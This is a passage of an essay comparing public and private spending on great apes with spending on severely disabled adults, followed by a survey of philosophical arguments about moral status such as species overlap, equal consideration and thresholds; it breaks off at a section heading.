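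1. Define the population. About three quarters of severely disabled adults receive services, while NIH accepts responsibility for only a third of the surviving former research chimpanzees. Dividing the same spending among everyone in each group gives about $89,000 and $8,700, a ratio of ten instead of five.
2. Count the spending. Government accounts leave out the parents who provide most disability care unpaid, and the donors who pay a quarter of Chimp Haven's costs.
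3. Remove what serves other purposes. A ranger who protects gorillas also protects elephants and a tourist industry.
4. Choose a scale, such as spending per individual, share of the budget, or spending per unit of welfare gained.
5. Set harms against benefits. NIH pays for the old age of animals that its researchers infected with hepatitis. Governments that employ rangers to guard orangutans also license companies to clear their forest. A budget for care records none of these harms.

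### What a planner's budget would reveal

The economic argument for inferring concern from spending starts with a planner who divides a fixed budget between two groups, apes (A) and disabled people (D). Let w be the weight she gives to a unit of welfare in a group, s the amount she spends on it, and B(s) the welfare that this spending produces. She chooses s_A and s_D to make

w_A × B_A(s_A) + w_D × B_D(s_D)

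as large as possible. If the last dollar would do more weighted good in the other group, she moves it there. She therefore stops when w_A × B′_A = w_D × B′_D, where B′ is the marginal benefit, meaning the extra welfare from one more dollar. Rearranging gives

w_A / w_D = B′_D / B′_A

The relative weight is the inverse ratio of the marginal benefits, so the formula does not include spending per head. If another $1,000 would do four times as much for an ape as for a disabled person, and the planner still leaves the money where it is, she must be giving the person's welfare four times the weight of the ape's.

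Average spending can be a badly misleading measure of moral concern. In an invented example, members of group P need food and shelter, while members of group Q also need a paid carer. If s is current spending per head in a group, in thousands of dollars, the next $1,000 adds 40/s units of welfare for a member of P and 400/s for a member of Q.

| | Spending per head, P | Spending per head, Q | Gain from next $1,000, P | Gain from next $1,000, Q | Weight of P relative to Q |
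|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 1 | $4,000 | $40,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Budget 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 40 | 10 |

The first planner values the two groups equally but spends ten times as much on each member of Q as on each member of P. The second spends the same on everyone, which gives P ten times the weight of Q.

The formula works only if one person controls both budgets, knows what the money achieves and can move it freely. No American official chooses between a chimpanzee's enclosure and a place in a group home. Congress authorises money for the chimpanzees, while Medicaid spending depends on who qualifies and what each state offers. Nobody has measured the marginal benefit for the two groups in a common unit. Years of life could be a starting point, but that measure would leave out pain, boredom and company.

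Researchers have come closer to measuring benefit per dollar for orangutans than for any other ape. In *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans*, Santika, Sherman and colleagues (2022) compared the animals' estimated distribution with what it would have been without each kind of conservation work. In Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, each $10,000 of annual spending on habitat protection was associated with about 7.4 more orangutans per 25 square kilometres. In Sabah, a Malaysian state on the same island, the figure was 2.2. These are average returns, so they only approximate the benefit of each additional dollar.

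Spending was nevertheless far higher in Sabah, at $676 a year per square kilometre of habitat against $85 in Kalimantan. Given the population densities in the same paper, that is very roughly $1,300 per orangutan in Sabah and $140 in Kalimantan. The planner's formula would imply that an orangutan in Sabah matters about three times as much as one in Kalimantan. The roughly tenfold gap in spending per orangutan, within a single species, far more likely arose because different governments and charities were paying and faced different land prices, wages and threats.

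Comparing wild orangutans with retired chimpanzees gives the same result. Erik Meijaard, one of Santika's co-authors, says in Mongabay's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022) that about 100,000 orangutans were lost over the 20 years and that the number would probably have been 135,000 without the spending. The spending came to $1.16 billion after inflation, or about $33,000 for each of the 35,000 orangutans saved, which is less than NIH pays for one chimpanzee over a year and a half. If a saved orangutan lives ten more years, each of those years costs $3,300, compared with $23,000 a year for the chimpanzee. Taken literally, the formula implies that people value the chimpanzee seven times as much. I know of no survey that shows this, and the figure of 35,000 is a modelled guess.

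### The ape and disability figures compared

The last column of this table shows each sum as a share of the roughly $10 trillion that American federal, state and local governments spend in total each year.

| | Number | Spending a year | Per individual | Per $1 million of American public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely or profoundly disabled adults receiving services | 181,000 | $21.7 billion | $120,000 | $2,170 |
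| NIH chimpanzees | 343 | $8 million | $23,000 | $0.80 |
| Wild apes, US conservation fund only | over 500,000 | up to $5 million | up to $10 | up to $0.50 |
| Wild apes, all sources worldwide, including private | about 500,000 | about $200 million | about $400 | not applicable |

These estimates are rough, but the gaps are large enough to survive the likely errors.

The five-to-one spending ratio between a disabled adult and a retired chimpanzee may partly reflect a higher regard for humans, but it also reflects the price of care. Many severely disabled adults need someone with them day and night, and wages make up most of the cost. Chimpanzees at Chimp Haven live in groups, so a few keepers can look after many of them.

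Spending per head also follows need, which makes it a poor measure of concern for severely disabled adults. All American public spending, including schools, pensions and the army, comes to about $30,000 per resident. Long-term support alone costs four times that for a severely disabled adult. If spending measured concern, Americans would have to value severely disabled adults far above typical ones. Yet participants in the rescue experiments either treated more and less capable humans equally or favoured the more capable, and doctors tend to be pessimistic about disabled patients' lives.

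NIH spends nearly 60 times as much on a retired chimpanzee as the whole world spends on a wild ape. Species and mental capacity can't explain this gap, because the animals barely differ in either. The spending gap between the chimpanzee and the disabled adult is only fivefold, and whatever causes the larger gap could easily cause the smaller one. The fivefold gap is therefore very weak evidence of speciesism.

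Severely disabled adults receive about 2,700 times as large a share of the budget as NIH's chimpanzees. Most of that difference arises because there are more than 500 times as many of the adults. Budget share shows how much of its resources a society gives up for a whole group, so it is the relevant measure for predicting what a much richer agent, such as an advanced AI, might spare for a weaker one. It is a poor measure of concern for an individual, because a tiny share can pay for generous care when the group is tiny.

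### Other reasons to pay

Restitution probably explains much of the spending on chimpanzees, since NIH pays for those in its own programme but not for other former research chimpanzees. The two groups have the same species and capacities and differ only in NIH's responsibility for them, so comparing them is a better natural experiment than any comparison between apes and humans. Many people feel they owe more to a being they have harmed than to a stranger, and they can feel this without thinking it has a higher moral status.

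Spending required by law may not reflect current attitudes. After Congress passed the CHIMP Act, NIH had to pay for chimpanzees' retirement whether or not its officials cared about the animals. States likewise have to fund institutional care for people who qualify under Medicaid. Such laws show that legislators once cared enough to pass them, but they reveal little about what voters would choose today.

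We may learn little about a moral dispute from a budget, as the fight over the Alamogordo chimpanzees shows. GAO found that NIH had spent $49,760 to move 121 chimpanzees to Chimp Haven, or $411 each, which is less than the cost of two weeks' care for one chimpanzee at any of the facilities. The cost of transport hardly mattered to the argument over the last animals.

Disabled people have relatives who vote, sue and testify before legislatures, and some vote themselves, while apes depend on campaigners who are not related to them. A politician who funds home care may be responding to a constituent exhausted by looking after her son, and the money partly pays for her relief. One could try to subtract the mother's benefit, but in many families the welfare of parent and child is too closely linked to separate.

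Spending also provides jobs and contracts. Disability services employ very many people, and the companies and charities that run them lobby for higher payment rates. State institutions are often major employers in small towns, which gives local politicians a reason to keep them open even when their residents would be better off elsewhere. Money for wild apes also supports tourism, carbon stores and other species, and a government could value these benefits without caring about the apes.

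Spending per animal is also harder to interpret when the population is falling. Santika and colleagues report that annual spending on orangutans rose from an average of $26 million in 2000–2005 to $67 million in 2015–2019, before adjusting for inflation. The number of orangutans fell over the same period, so spending per animal rose faster than total spending, and part of the per-animal increase reflects the failure to protect them.

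### Chimpanzee grants and institutional inertia

Institutions may also keep paying for something because they have always paid for it. In *An Economic Analysis of Chimpanzee Housing and Maintenance in U.S. Laboratories*, Capaldo, Owens and Lary attribute the upkeep of laboratory chimpanzees to path dependency, in which past decisions limit present ones even after the original reasons have gone. They wrote for the New England Anti-Vivisection Society, which campaigns against research on chimpanzees, so it matters which of their figures an opponent could check.

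Five laboratories received about $30 million from NIH in 2009 to house and maintain chimpanzees, though some of the grants also covered other primates. By around 2010, 80–90% of laboratory chimpanzees were not in active studies. Indirect costs, such as administration and building upkeep, took 39–71% of the grants that Capaldo and colleagues examined, averaging 51%. Laboratories could also lease their animals to outside researchers and keep the fees. At Alamogordo, the contractor's payment did not fall as chimpanzees died, so the cost per survivor rose. One Texas laboratory received almost $60 a day for each chimpanzee in 2008 and spent 75 cents of it on food.

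These arrangements gave laboratories a reason to keep chimpanzees they weren't using, and they mean that the size of a grant overstates what the animals received. But Capaldo and colleagues go too far in treating indirect costs as close to profit, since a chimpanzee needs a heated building whoever owns it. Their main comparison is between a sanctuary that spent $36 a day per animal and two laboratories that received $67 and $53. But the average for all five laboratories was $40, and one received only $21.

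Events since then partly support them. NIH ended invasive research and moved most of its chimpanzees to a sanctuary, so the laboratories' interest delayed retirement but did not prevent it. NIH kept spending because it chose not to kill the surviving chimpanzees. That choice is probably the clearest sign of concern in the programme, since killing them would have saved nearly all the money.

### Endangered-species budgets

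American agencies report what they spend on individual endangered species, so economists can study what governments seem to value across hundreds of cases. Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman were the first to do this. Their 1994 working paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, compared "scientific" characteristics, such as a species' risk of extinction and its genetic uniqueness, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether people regard it as a higher form of life. Large animals and favoured groups received more money, as did species at lower risk of extinction. Harvard Magazine (1999) gives the example of the northern spotted owl, a subspecies with close relatives in little danger, on which the government spent $26.4 million in three years.

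In the published version, *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (1996), they concluded that visceral characteristics matter much more than scientific ones overall. They don't claim that a rational planner would weigh the characteristics this way. Their later paper, *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation* (1998), argues that the central problem is that nobody has settled what the spending is supposed to maximise.

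Borck, in *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, repeated the analysis with vertebrate data for 1989–1997 and again found more money going to less endangered species. He points out that large animals may simply cost more to save, and that he could not separate higher costs from a preference for large animals. His data also had no direct measure of charisma. Species received more money if a senator from one of their home states sat on the subcommittee that controlled the budget. A species whose protection conflicted with economic development received more than one without such a conflict, even if the agency ranked the species with the conflict as its lowest priority and the other as its highest.

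Conflict makes it harder to infer concern from spending. When a species is in the way of a dam or a housing estate, money goes to lawsuits, surveys and negotiations. High spending may then reflect how strongly people resist protecting the species.

Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, used a much longer run of data, from 1993 to 2016, and added plants and invertebrates. The strong preference for vertebrates held up well, but they found no clear preference among mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Spending rose with threat, by about 15% for each step on a three-point scale, whereas earlier results had shown money flowing away from the most endangered species. Species in conflict with development still received around 30% more in their main model. Chinook salmon and steelhead trout, which both have large commercial and recreational value, received nearly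 a third of all the money.

European and global budgets show the same preference for vertebrates. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* calculates that the EU's LIFE programme invested 468 times as much per vertebrate species as per invertebrate species. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025), vertebrates received 83% of nearly $2 billion for conservation projects around the world between 1992 and 2016. Apes should benefit from this preference because they are large mammals with expressive faces. But this money is allocated to protect species rather than individual animals, so a species with few members can receive very large sums per animal. High Country News reported that the United States was spending nearly $5 million to recover a single Florida panther, which would pay for about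 40 years of support for a severely disabled adult.

### What people say they would pay

Contingent valuation avoids some of the politics by asking people directly what their household would pay, often as a yearly tax, for a programme such as one that would double a species' numbers. Moore and colleagues collected 48 such estimates for 36 species listed under American law. For most of the species, with salmon the main exception, total willingness to pay was between ten and a hundred times direct government spending.

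The totals are so large partly because researchers multiply a small amount per household by a very large number of households. If each of some 130 million American households would pay $10 a year for a species, the total is $1.3 billion a year. The total depends heavily on which people researchers include, so Moore and colleagues repeated the calculation using only people who live within the species' range. Willingness to pay still exceeded spending for about 90% of the species. Respondents also usually value one species at a time, and someone who offers $10 for wolves may not have another $10 for each of the 1,600 other listed species. But direct spending leaves out what landowners lose when the law stops them from building or logging, which may be much more than the agencies spend.

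Great apes are not among the 36 species. Economists have surveyed tourists about what they would pay to see gorillas and orangutans, but a visitor who pays for a permit is buying an experience. To measure concern, researchers would have to survey people who never expect to see an ape, and ideally ask the same people about care for disabled strangers. I have not found a survey that did this.

Even in a good survey, answers often barely change with the number of animals. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in the early 1990s what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. One group heard that the programme would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That makes a bird worth 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third, so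 a researcher can produce almost any value per animal by choosing the number in the question. Exxon, which faced large claims for the damage from its 1989 oil spill in Alaska, paid for the research.

The usual psychological explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and answer according to how strongly they feel about it. Another is that they are paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and $80 buys about as much satisfaction however many birds are saved. But some insensitivity to the number is reasonable. The survey described even 200,000 birds as only about 2% of the population, so someone who cares about the survival of the species has little reason to pay more to save that many. That reason doesn't apply to someone who cares about each bird's suffering. People are also insensitive to numbers when they give money to save human lives, so the insensitivity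 doesn't show that they hold animals in low regard.

If respondents would pay the same to save 700 chimpanzees as to save the last 700 Tapanuli orangutans, a researcher can't tell whether they value the animals equally or responded only to the picture of an ape.

### What people actually give

Donors give their own money, and no law requires them to. According to WellBeing International, the three largest American chimpanzee sanctuaries raise more than twice as much from private sources each year as NIH spends on its chimpanzees. Most of these donors had no part in the experiments, so restitution explains their gifts less well than it explains NIH's budget. But they are a small, self-selected group, so their giving is weak evidence of what a typical taxpayer would give.

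Donors share some of the biases in public budgets. *Factors Influencing the Sponsoring of Animals in Slovak Zoos* found that donors gave more to mammals than to any other class of vertebrate, and more to threatened mammals than to other mammals. Whether a species was threatened made no difference to donations for the other classes.

Orangutan conservation shows that concern for individual animals and concern for how many survive can lead to different spending. Mongabay reports that Western donors respond strongly to the rescue and rehabilitation of orphaned or displaced orangutans. This work took 18% of conservation spending in Kalimantan, but Santika and colleagues found that protecting forest kept far more orangutans alive per dollar. Charities reply that the money comes from people who care about animal rights, and that it would not otherwise have gone to conservation. If they are right,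 the donors most concerned about individual apes are paying for work that saves relatively few of them.

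## Justifications based on what an individual can feel, think or do

Surveys and budgets record how people treat apes and severely disabled humans, but they can't show whether the difference in treatment is justified. The most common justification is that humans can do something apes cannot. The species overlap argument challenges every justification of this kind.

### The species overlap argument

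1. A mental capacity can justify ranking every human above every animal only if all humans have it and no animal does.
2. Any mental capacity that all humans have, some animals have too.
3. So no mental capacity is shared by all humans and lacked by all animals.
4. So no mental capacity can justify ranking every human above every animal.

The second premise is a factual claim. Nearly all humans can feel pain, but so can apes. Altmann, in *Marginal Cases Versus Species Normality*, gives the example of speech. Some humans are born without the capacity for it, but most people still think they matter morally. In *Some animals are more equal than others*, a 1978 paper, Leslie Francis and Richard Norman object that Singer exaggerates the overlap. They argue that a normal three-year-old reasons and talks far better than any ape, so infants are a difficulty only for about the first two years. Their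 objection narrows the overlap, but the premise still holds if even one human never develops past that stage. McMahan points out that brain development can stop at any stage, so such a human very likely exists.

The argument is old. The third-century Greek philosopher Porphyry, in *On Abstinence from Eating Animals*, is usually read as calling it absurd to extend justice to people who live by their senses alone, without intellect or reason, but deny it to the ox that pulls the plough. In the eighteenth century the Danish philosopher Laurids Smith objected to the claim that only those who understand duties can have rights, because it would exclude children. The New York court that turned down the chimpanzees in 2014 relied on a similar claim. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old infant, in a passage quoted in the study guide *Peter Singer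 animal liberation*. Singer made the argument famous in the 1970s, and the American philosopher Tom Regan defended it in a 1979 paper. A critic, Jan Narveson, gave it its other name, "the argument from marginal cases".

### Raising one group or lowering the other

If capacities alone decide moral status, then an ape and a human with the same capacities have the same status. The argument does not establish what that status is.

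Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* challenges people who deny animals full moral consideration because animals lack certain intellectual capacities. Most people find it intolerable to exclude humans who lack them, so they have to give up this reason for excluding animals. But someone could keep the reason and exclude those humans too, as R. G. Frey, a philosopher who defended animal experiments, reluctantly did. He held that if medical benefits justify painful experiments on animals, they could also justify them on some severely disabled humans.

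McMahan thinks the two standards should converge, mostly by people treating animals better. He accepts that full convergence has troubling results in either direction. An infant with anencephaly is born without the higher brain and cannot be conscious. If killing her is seriously wrong, and only capacities matter, then killing an animal that cannot be conscious must be seriously wrong too. If people instead lowered the human standard, scientists could use radically disabled humans in any experiment that they may now perform on comparable animals.

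According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas reject this choice, arguing that we are more certain that all humans are equal, and superior to other animals, than we are of any argument against it. Strong convictions are evidence in ethics, and this one gives us a reason to suspect a mistake in Frey's reasoning. But the conviction combines two claims. We could accept that all humans are equal and still raise apes to the same level. Only the claim that humans are superior rules that out, and it is less secure, since a sizeable minority of participants in *Humans first* put a more capable chimpanzee before a human.

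The overlap also can't show which capacities matter. *Marginal cases on trial*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that intelligence could be a bad standard even if there were no overlap. If every human were more intelligent than every ape, the argument from overlap would fail, but that wouldn't show that intelligence makes a being matter more. Showing that a capacity matters requires an account of why it does.

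### Suffering and equal consideration

Singer points out in *All Animals are Equal* that people differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and sensitivity to pain, so human equality can't depend on people being equal in these respects. He therefore treats equality as a rule about how to weigh interests, and holds that any being who can suffer or enjoy life has interests to weigh. Bonnie Steinbock, a critic of Singer, suggests in *Speciesism and the idea of equality* (1978) that writers on human equality chose the capacity to suffer because it is a lowest common denominator, which makes it hard for them to leave animals out.

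Singer holds that if an experiment would hurt an ape and a severely disabled person equally and produce the same benefits, using one is no easier to justify than using the other. In 1993 Singer and Paola Cavalieri launched the Great Ape Project, which called for apes to have rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture.

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, questions whether Singer has shown that species is irrelevant. Someone might think that human pain counts for more. Singer would call this a prejudice, but Kagan replies that Singer also relies on an intuition when he draws the line at the capacity to suffer. Hopster answers that Singer's intuition has more support because it fits the widely held values of fairness and non-discrimination. The intuition that human pain counts for more resembles a racist's claim that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Hopster adds that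 favouring humans benefits the people who do it, so they would probably find it intuitive whether or not it was right.

The comparison with racism is the better reply. A self-serving origin gives us less reason to trust an intuition, but sympathy for suffering has an evolutionary history too, so explaining where intuitions come from could undermine both sides. Hopster also argues that Singer's rule of giving equal weight to similar interests is clear only when humans and apes have similar interests. Many human interests depend on language and culture, and it is hard to say what equal consideration requires when an ape has no comparable interest.

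### Equal pain and unequal deaths

Equal consideration does not imply that all lives have equal value. Suppose a woman of typical ability, a man with a severe cognitive disability and a chimpanzee have the same illness. The common form, if untreated, will cause each of them equal pain for a day, and a rarer form is fatal. The invented figures below measure loss in units of welfare, assuming that the woman has 40 years left at 10 units a year and the other two each have 20 years left at 6 units a year.

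| | Woman | Disabled man | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a day of pain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from death | 400 | 120 | 120 |

If a woman and a chimpanzee are in equal pain and there is one dose of painkiller, the doctor should toss a coin. If the chimpanzee's pain is slightly worse, perhaps because it can't understand that the pain will stop, the chimpanzee should get the dose. If both need a life-saving drug and there is only one dose, the woman should get it, because she would lose more by dying. The doctor can reach these decisions while giving equal losses equal weight, whoever suffers them.

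On these figures, the view gives the doctor no reason to save the disabled man over the chimpanzee, although most participants in *Humans first* would save the human in such a pair. The results also depend largely on the assumption that a year of the man's life is worth 6 units. People who know him might say that he enjoys his days as much as anyone. If each year were worth 10 units to all three, the woman would lose twice as much as the man, but only because she has twice as long to live.

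The example leaves out effects on others, such as the man's parents, and assumes that a richer mental life makes each year more valuable. Singer also argues that death is worse for beings who see themselves as existing over time, because they can want to go on living and make plans that death would stop them from carrying out. Great apes may be able to see themselves this way to some degree, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities may not.

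### Subjects of a life

Regan thinks Singer's theory gives animals too little protection. If only total welfare counts, a large enough benefit to others could justify killing an innocent person. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan argues that every "subject-of-a-life" has inherent value, and that nobody may treat such a being merely as a means to benefit others. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, perception, memory, feelings and some sense of its own future. It can act to get what it wants, and its life can go well or badly for it, regardless of its use to anyone else. Regan thinks all mentally normal mammals over a year old qualify.

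Regan argues that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value, so an ape has the same basic right to respect as a typical adult human. It would therefore be wrong for laboratories to infect chimpanzees to develop a vaccine, however many lives it would save. People with severe cognitive disabilities almost certainly qualify as subjects-of-a-life too, since they have preferences, memories and attachments. Some people with profound disabilities might lack a sense of their own future and so might not qualify. Regan doesn't exclude them, because he holds only that being a subject-of-a-life is enough for inherent value, and leaves open whether a being could have it on other grounds.

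Like Singer, Regan accepts that death can be a greater loss for some than for others. He imagines four ordinary adults and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. He would throw out the dog, because it would lose fewer opportunities by dying than any of the humans would. He would do the same with a million dogs, because he does not think many smaller losses can add up to outweigh a larger one. Critics find this hard to reconcile with his view that the dog and the humans have equal inherent value. Regan can reply that inherent value forbids using the dog as a tool, which is different from deciding who drowns when someone must. But if a severely disabled man would lose no more by dying than an ape would, the lifeboat rule gives no reason to save him rather than the ape.

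### Persons and a weaker morality below them

McMahan divides morality into two tiers. Beings above a threshold of psychological capacity are persons and must be respected. Killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their intelligence, age or temperament, and nobody may kill one merely to save several. Below the threshold, only a being's interests count. How wrong it is to kill such a being depends mainly on how much it loses. McMahan measures this loss by the value of the future it would have had, discounted if its mind is only weakly connected to that future by memory, anticipation and plans. Sacrificing one such being may be right if it produces more good overall.

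In the vaccine dilemma described earlier, the lower tier would normally permit killing 10 chimpanzees to save only a few more than 10. Most participants wanted a much larger gain or ruled out the killing altogether, so their view is closer to a weak form of respect than to simply adding up interests.

For apes, the result depends on where McMahan's threshold lies. An ape that is self-aware and can plan may come close to it, and better evidence of these abilities strengthens its claim. On McMahan's view, the capacities of people with radical cognitive disabilities place them in the lower tier, alongside animals with similar minds. He holds that their relatives still have special duties to them, which other people must respect, so he does not conclude that families should treat them as animals. But these duties depend on relationships, and an orphan who had none would have less protection.

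### Degrees of status

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan rejects both equal status for all animals and a single division between persons and the rest. He proposes a hierarchy in which status rises with a being's mental capacities. A lizard counts for something, an elephant for more and a typical human for more still. Status also affects how much a given interest matters, which can be written as

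moral weight of a loss = status × size of the loss

For Singer, everyone has a status of 1, so multiplying by status changes nothing. Suppose instead that the woman in the earlier example has a status of 1 and the chimpanzee 0.5. The chimpanzee's day of pain then counts for 5 instead of 10, and its death for 60 instead of 120. Its limited capacities have now lowered the weight of its death twice, because they had already reduced how much it had to lose. The discount for pain is harder to defend, because being unable to do arithmetic, for example, doesn't make pain less intense.

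Kagan's main reply concerns fair distribution. Many people believe that those who are worst off should have priority. A mouse has a much poorer life than almost any human, so if mice had the same status as humans, we would have to give them enormous resources under this principle. Kagan thinks that is absurd and concludes that a mouse's claims count for less. Singer can avoid this conclusion by rejecting priority for the worst off, since a utilitarian cares about total welfare and not how it is shared. But Kagan's argument is strong for anyone who accepts such a principle.

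Kagan also argues that any being with any autonomy, meaning the ability to form preferences and choose among them, has some right not to be sacrificed for others, and that this right grows stronger with autonomy. Apes would therefore have substantial rights, though weaker than an ordinary adult's. The same reasoning would give a gifted adult slightly more status than an average one. Kagan avoids many such distinctions in practice by recommending a few broad levels of status, because nobody could measure each individual and act on the result.

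A human with a severe cognitive disability would rank near an ape on present capacities alone. Kagan has suggested that what an individual could have been may also matter. A man whose brain was damaged before birth could have had typical human capacities, while a chimpanzee could have had them only if the world had been very different. The philosopher David DeGrazia asks why this bad luck should raise the man's status, and compares it to a consolation prize for a near miss. Bad luck may be a reason to compensate someone, but it is not obvious why it would make his interests count for more. It is also unclear how the suggestion applies when the disability is genetic, because the same individual might not have been able to exist without it.

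### Caring and learning from a carer

Another approach looks for a morally important capacity that people with severe cognitive disabilities do have. Philosophers have proposed the capacities to communicate with other humans, to give and receive love, and to form relationships of mutual care. Agnieszka Jaworska proposes the capacity to care about something. Caring is more than wanting. A man who wants a biscuit may forget it once the plate has gone, but if he cares about his sister, he is glad when she visits, anxious when she is ill and sad when she leaves. These emotions follow how things go for her over time. Jaworska holds that the capacity to care is enough for full moral status, even in someone who can't reflect on it or put it into words.

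Many people with severe intellectual disability clearly care in this sense. Some with profound disability may not, or may be unable to show it. At least some apes also seem to meet this test. The long companionship of Huey and Pancake, the retired laboratory chimpanzees, looks like caring. In Ivory Coast's Taï forest, Christophe Boesch and colleagues recorded 18 adoptions of orphaned chimpanzees, about half of them by males. A critic could explain such behaviour by simpler attachments, but would then have to interpret similar behaviour in a disabled human just as cautiously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that these more inclusive accounts exclude some humans and may include some animals.

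Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum have a more elaborate proposal that is meant to separate a human infant from a dog with similar abilities. It relies on the difference between doing something badly and doing it incompletely. A beginner who slowly presses piano keys to learn a tune is already playing the piano, though incompletely, because her activity is part of learning to play. A child who smiles whenever her father smiles is following a simple rule, and if he is raising her to reason for herself, following that rule is likewise an incomplete form of reasoning.

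According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal requires that it be reasonable for the carer to aim at the learner's mental development, and that the learner's activities be a feasible way to pursue that aim. Jaworska and Tannenbaum reply that even if a disabled adult never learns to reason as most people do, his carer can still use full development as a standard for choosing the next best aim, such as helping him choose his own clothes. A dog's carer has no reason to adopt that standard, because a dog can flourish completely without sophisticated reasoning. The disabled man's capacity to take part in such a relationship gives him higher status, so he keeps that status even if nobody is looking after him.

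Apes are a harder case than dogs. When apes raised among humans begin to learn signs or symbols, their first steps look much like the incomplete activities that Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe. Kanzi's training was a feasible way of developing some of his abilities, though perhaps not the full range. Whether the account covers him then depends on whether it was reasonable to want him to develop in that way. If it was unreasonable because an ape flourishes without human language, the standard comes from what is normal for its species. The proposal, which began from individual capacity, then needs the kind of justification discussed in the next section.

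The argument also leaves out humans who are conscious but can't imitate even the simplest of these activities. It supports giving those who can a higher status than a dog's, but does not establish that their status is as high as a typical adult's.

Since it is hard to know what someone with little speech or movement can do, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests presuming that all humans have full moral status. The longer relatives and carers spend with a person, the more understanding they often find in her, and treating her as someone who may respond can help her to develop. Wrongly denying her full moral status could be disastrous for her. This is a good reason for caution, but its strength depends on how likely the mistake is. It barely applies to an infant without a higher brain, but it has some force for apes, whose abilities people also underestimated for a long time.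 The entry argues, though, that other humans are more likely to respond than apes are, because they share our kind of body and our ways of expressing feeling.

### A minimum with no further gain above it

Any account based on capacities has to explain why clever people don't have higher moral status than others. John Rawls gave the standard answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that equality among people rests on a range property, which a thing either has or lacks even though it depends on something that varies. Being inside a circle is a range property, because points inside a circle lie at different distances from its edge but are all equally inside it. The property Rawls chose for people is the capacity to have a view of what makes a life good and a sense of justice. In his view, anyone who has this capacity to the minimum degree is owed equal justice, and having more of it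 doesn't entitle a person to more.

The circle shows that such a view is consistent, but not why extra capacity should be irrelevant when capacity was supposed to be the reason for status. Richard Arneson develops the objection by imagining a being that chooses its lunch three times in its life, once a decade, and sets no other goals. If any capacity for choice is enough, this being has the same status as a typical adult. If the minimum is higher, defenders of the view have to explain why falling below it matters so much when differences above it don't matter at all.

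In his 2011 paper *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, Ian Carter offers a moral reason to ignore differences in ability above the minimum, which Rawls's geometric analogy does not provide. He argues that respecting people as agents includes declining to examine and grade their abilities, an attitude he calls opacity respect. An official who ranked citizens' votes by their powers of reasoning would be treating them with contempt, even if the ranking were accurate.

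But someone has to assess a being's capacities at least once to find out whether it reaches the minimum. Carter's argument therefore offers little to the people whose status is in dispute. A person with a mild intellectual disability reaches the minimum and so has the same status as anyone else, but a person with a radical disability or an ape might not reach it. If some apes did, we could not consistently rank them below humans for reasoning less well.

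### Whether the choice of minimum is arbitrary

Wherever the minimum lies, a being just below it differs only slightly from one just above it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that nobody has a principled reason for drawing the line at one degree of a capacity rather than the next. Physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, but no comparable law explains why a certain amount of self-control makes a being a person. Societies can settle a voting age by convention, but convention is a poor basis for deciding who may be killed, because a society could choose a convention that suits its prejudices.

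The usual reply is that the line is vague. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, yet some men are clearly tall and others clearly short. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* responds that the vague zone must have edges, which are just as arbitrary. But the edges may also be vague, as they are for "tall". The paper's stronger response is that vagueness is harmless when little depends on it, but here a tiny difference in capacity could decide whether a being may be sacrificed for others. McMahan admits the problem and proposes an intermediate status for beings that neither clearly have nor clearly lack autonomy.

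Kagan's solution is to let any degree of autonomy bring some status. This avoids a higher cut-off, but someone still has to decide when a being has any autonomy at all, and that depends on memory, understanding and other abilities that also vary by degrees. Kagan must also either let status keep rising with autonomy, which gives up human equality, or accept that Arneson's lunch-chooser has the same status as everyone else.

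*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* concludes that a theory of moral status needs thresholds, but that less should depend on them. Suppose the threshold is 5 on some scale of capacity, a dolphin is at 4 and a three-year-old child is at 6. A view with a sharp break at the threshold might give the dolphin a status of 4 and the child a status of 10. The paper would allow only a moderate difference between them, because the threshold could just as reasonably have been 4. It would allow a large difference in status only between beings whose capacities are far apart.

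This is a problem for anyone who believes both that persons are equal and that they rank far above all animals. If persons are equal, a typical adult has the same status as a person just above the minimum, whose status is only moderately higher than that of an ape just below it. The adult's status is therefore only moderately higher than the ape's. Anyone who wants a large gap between the adult and the ape must also accept a gap between the adult and the person just above the minimum. The paper favors keeping human equality and giving up the large gap, and concludes that minor medical advances or entertainment can't justify harming apes.

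The conclusion depends on the capacities humans and animals actually have. If every human were far above the threshold and every animal far below it, a theory could have moral status rise steeply between them, without an abrupt step, and then level off. All humans could then have equal status, far above that of any animal. But the capacities of some humans and animals overlap, so this doesn't work for anyone who wants to include all humans, because some would be in the range where status is still rising, or below it. A moderate threshold helps disabled people just under the minimum, who lose only a little status by missing it. It makes little difference to someone with the most profound disability, who may be far below the minimum.

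## Justifications based on species, relationships and social agreement

Any mental capacity that all humans have is also found in some apes, so anyone who wants to give every human a higher moral status than every ape must justify it by something other than individual ability. The remaining candidates are species, relationships, and the rules people would agree to live by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of such accounts suggests that none yet covers all cognitively impaired humans without giving most animals the same status.

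### The status of a kind

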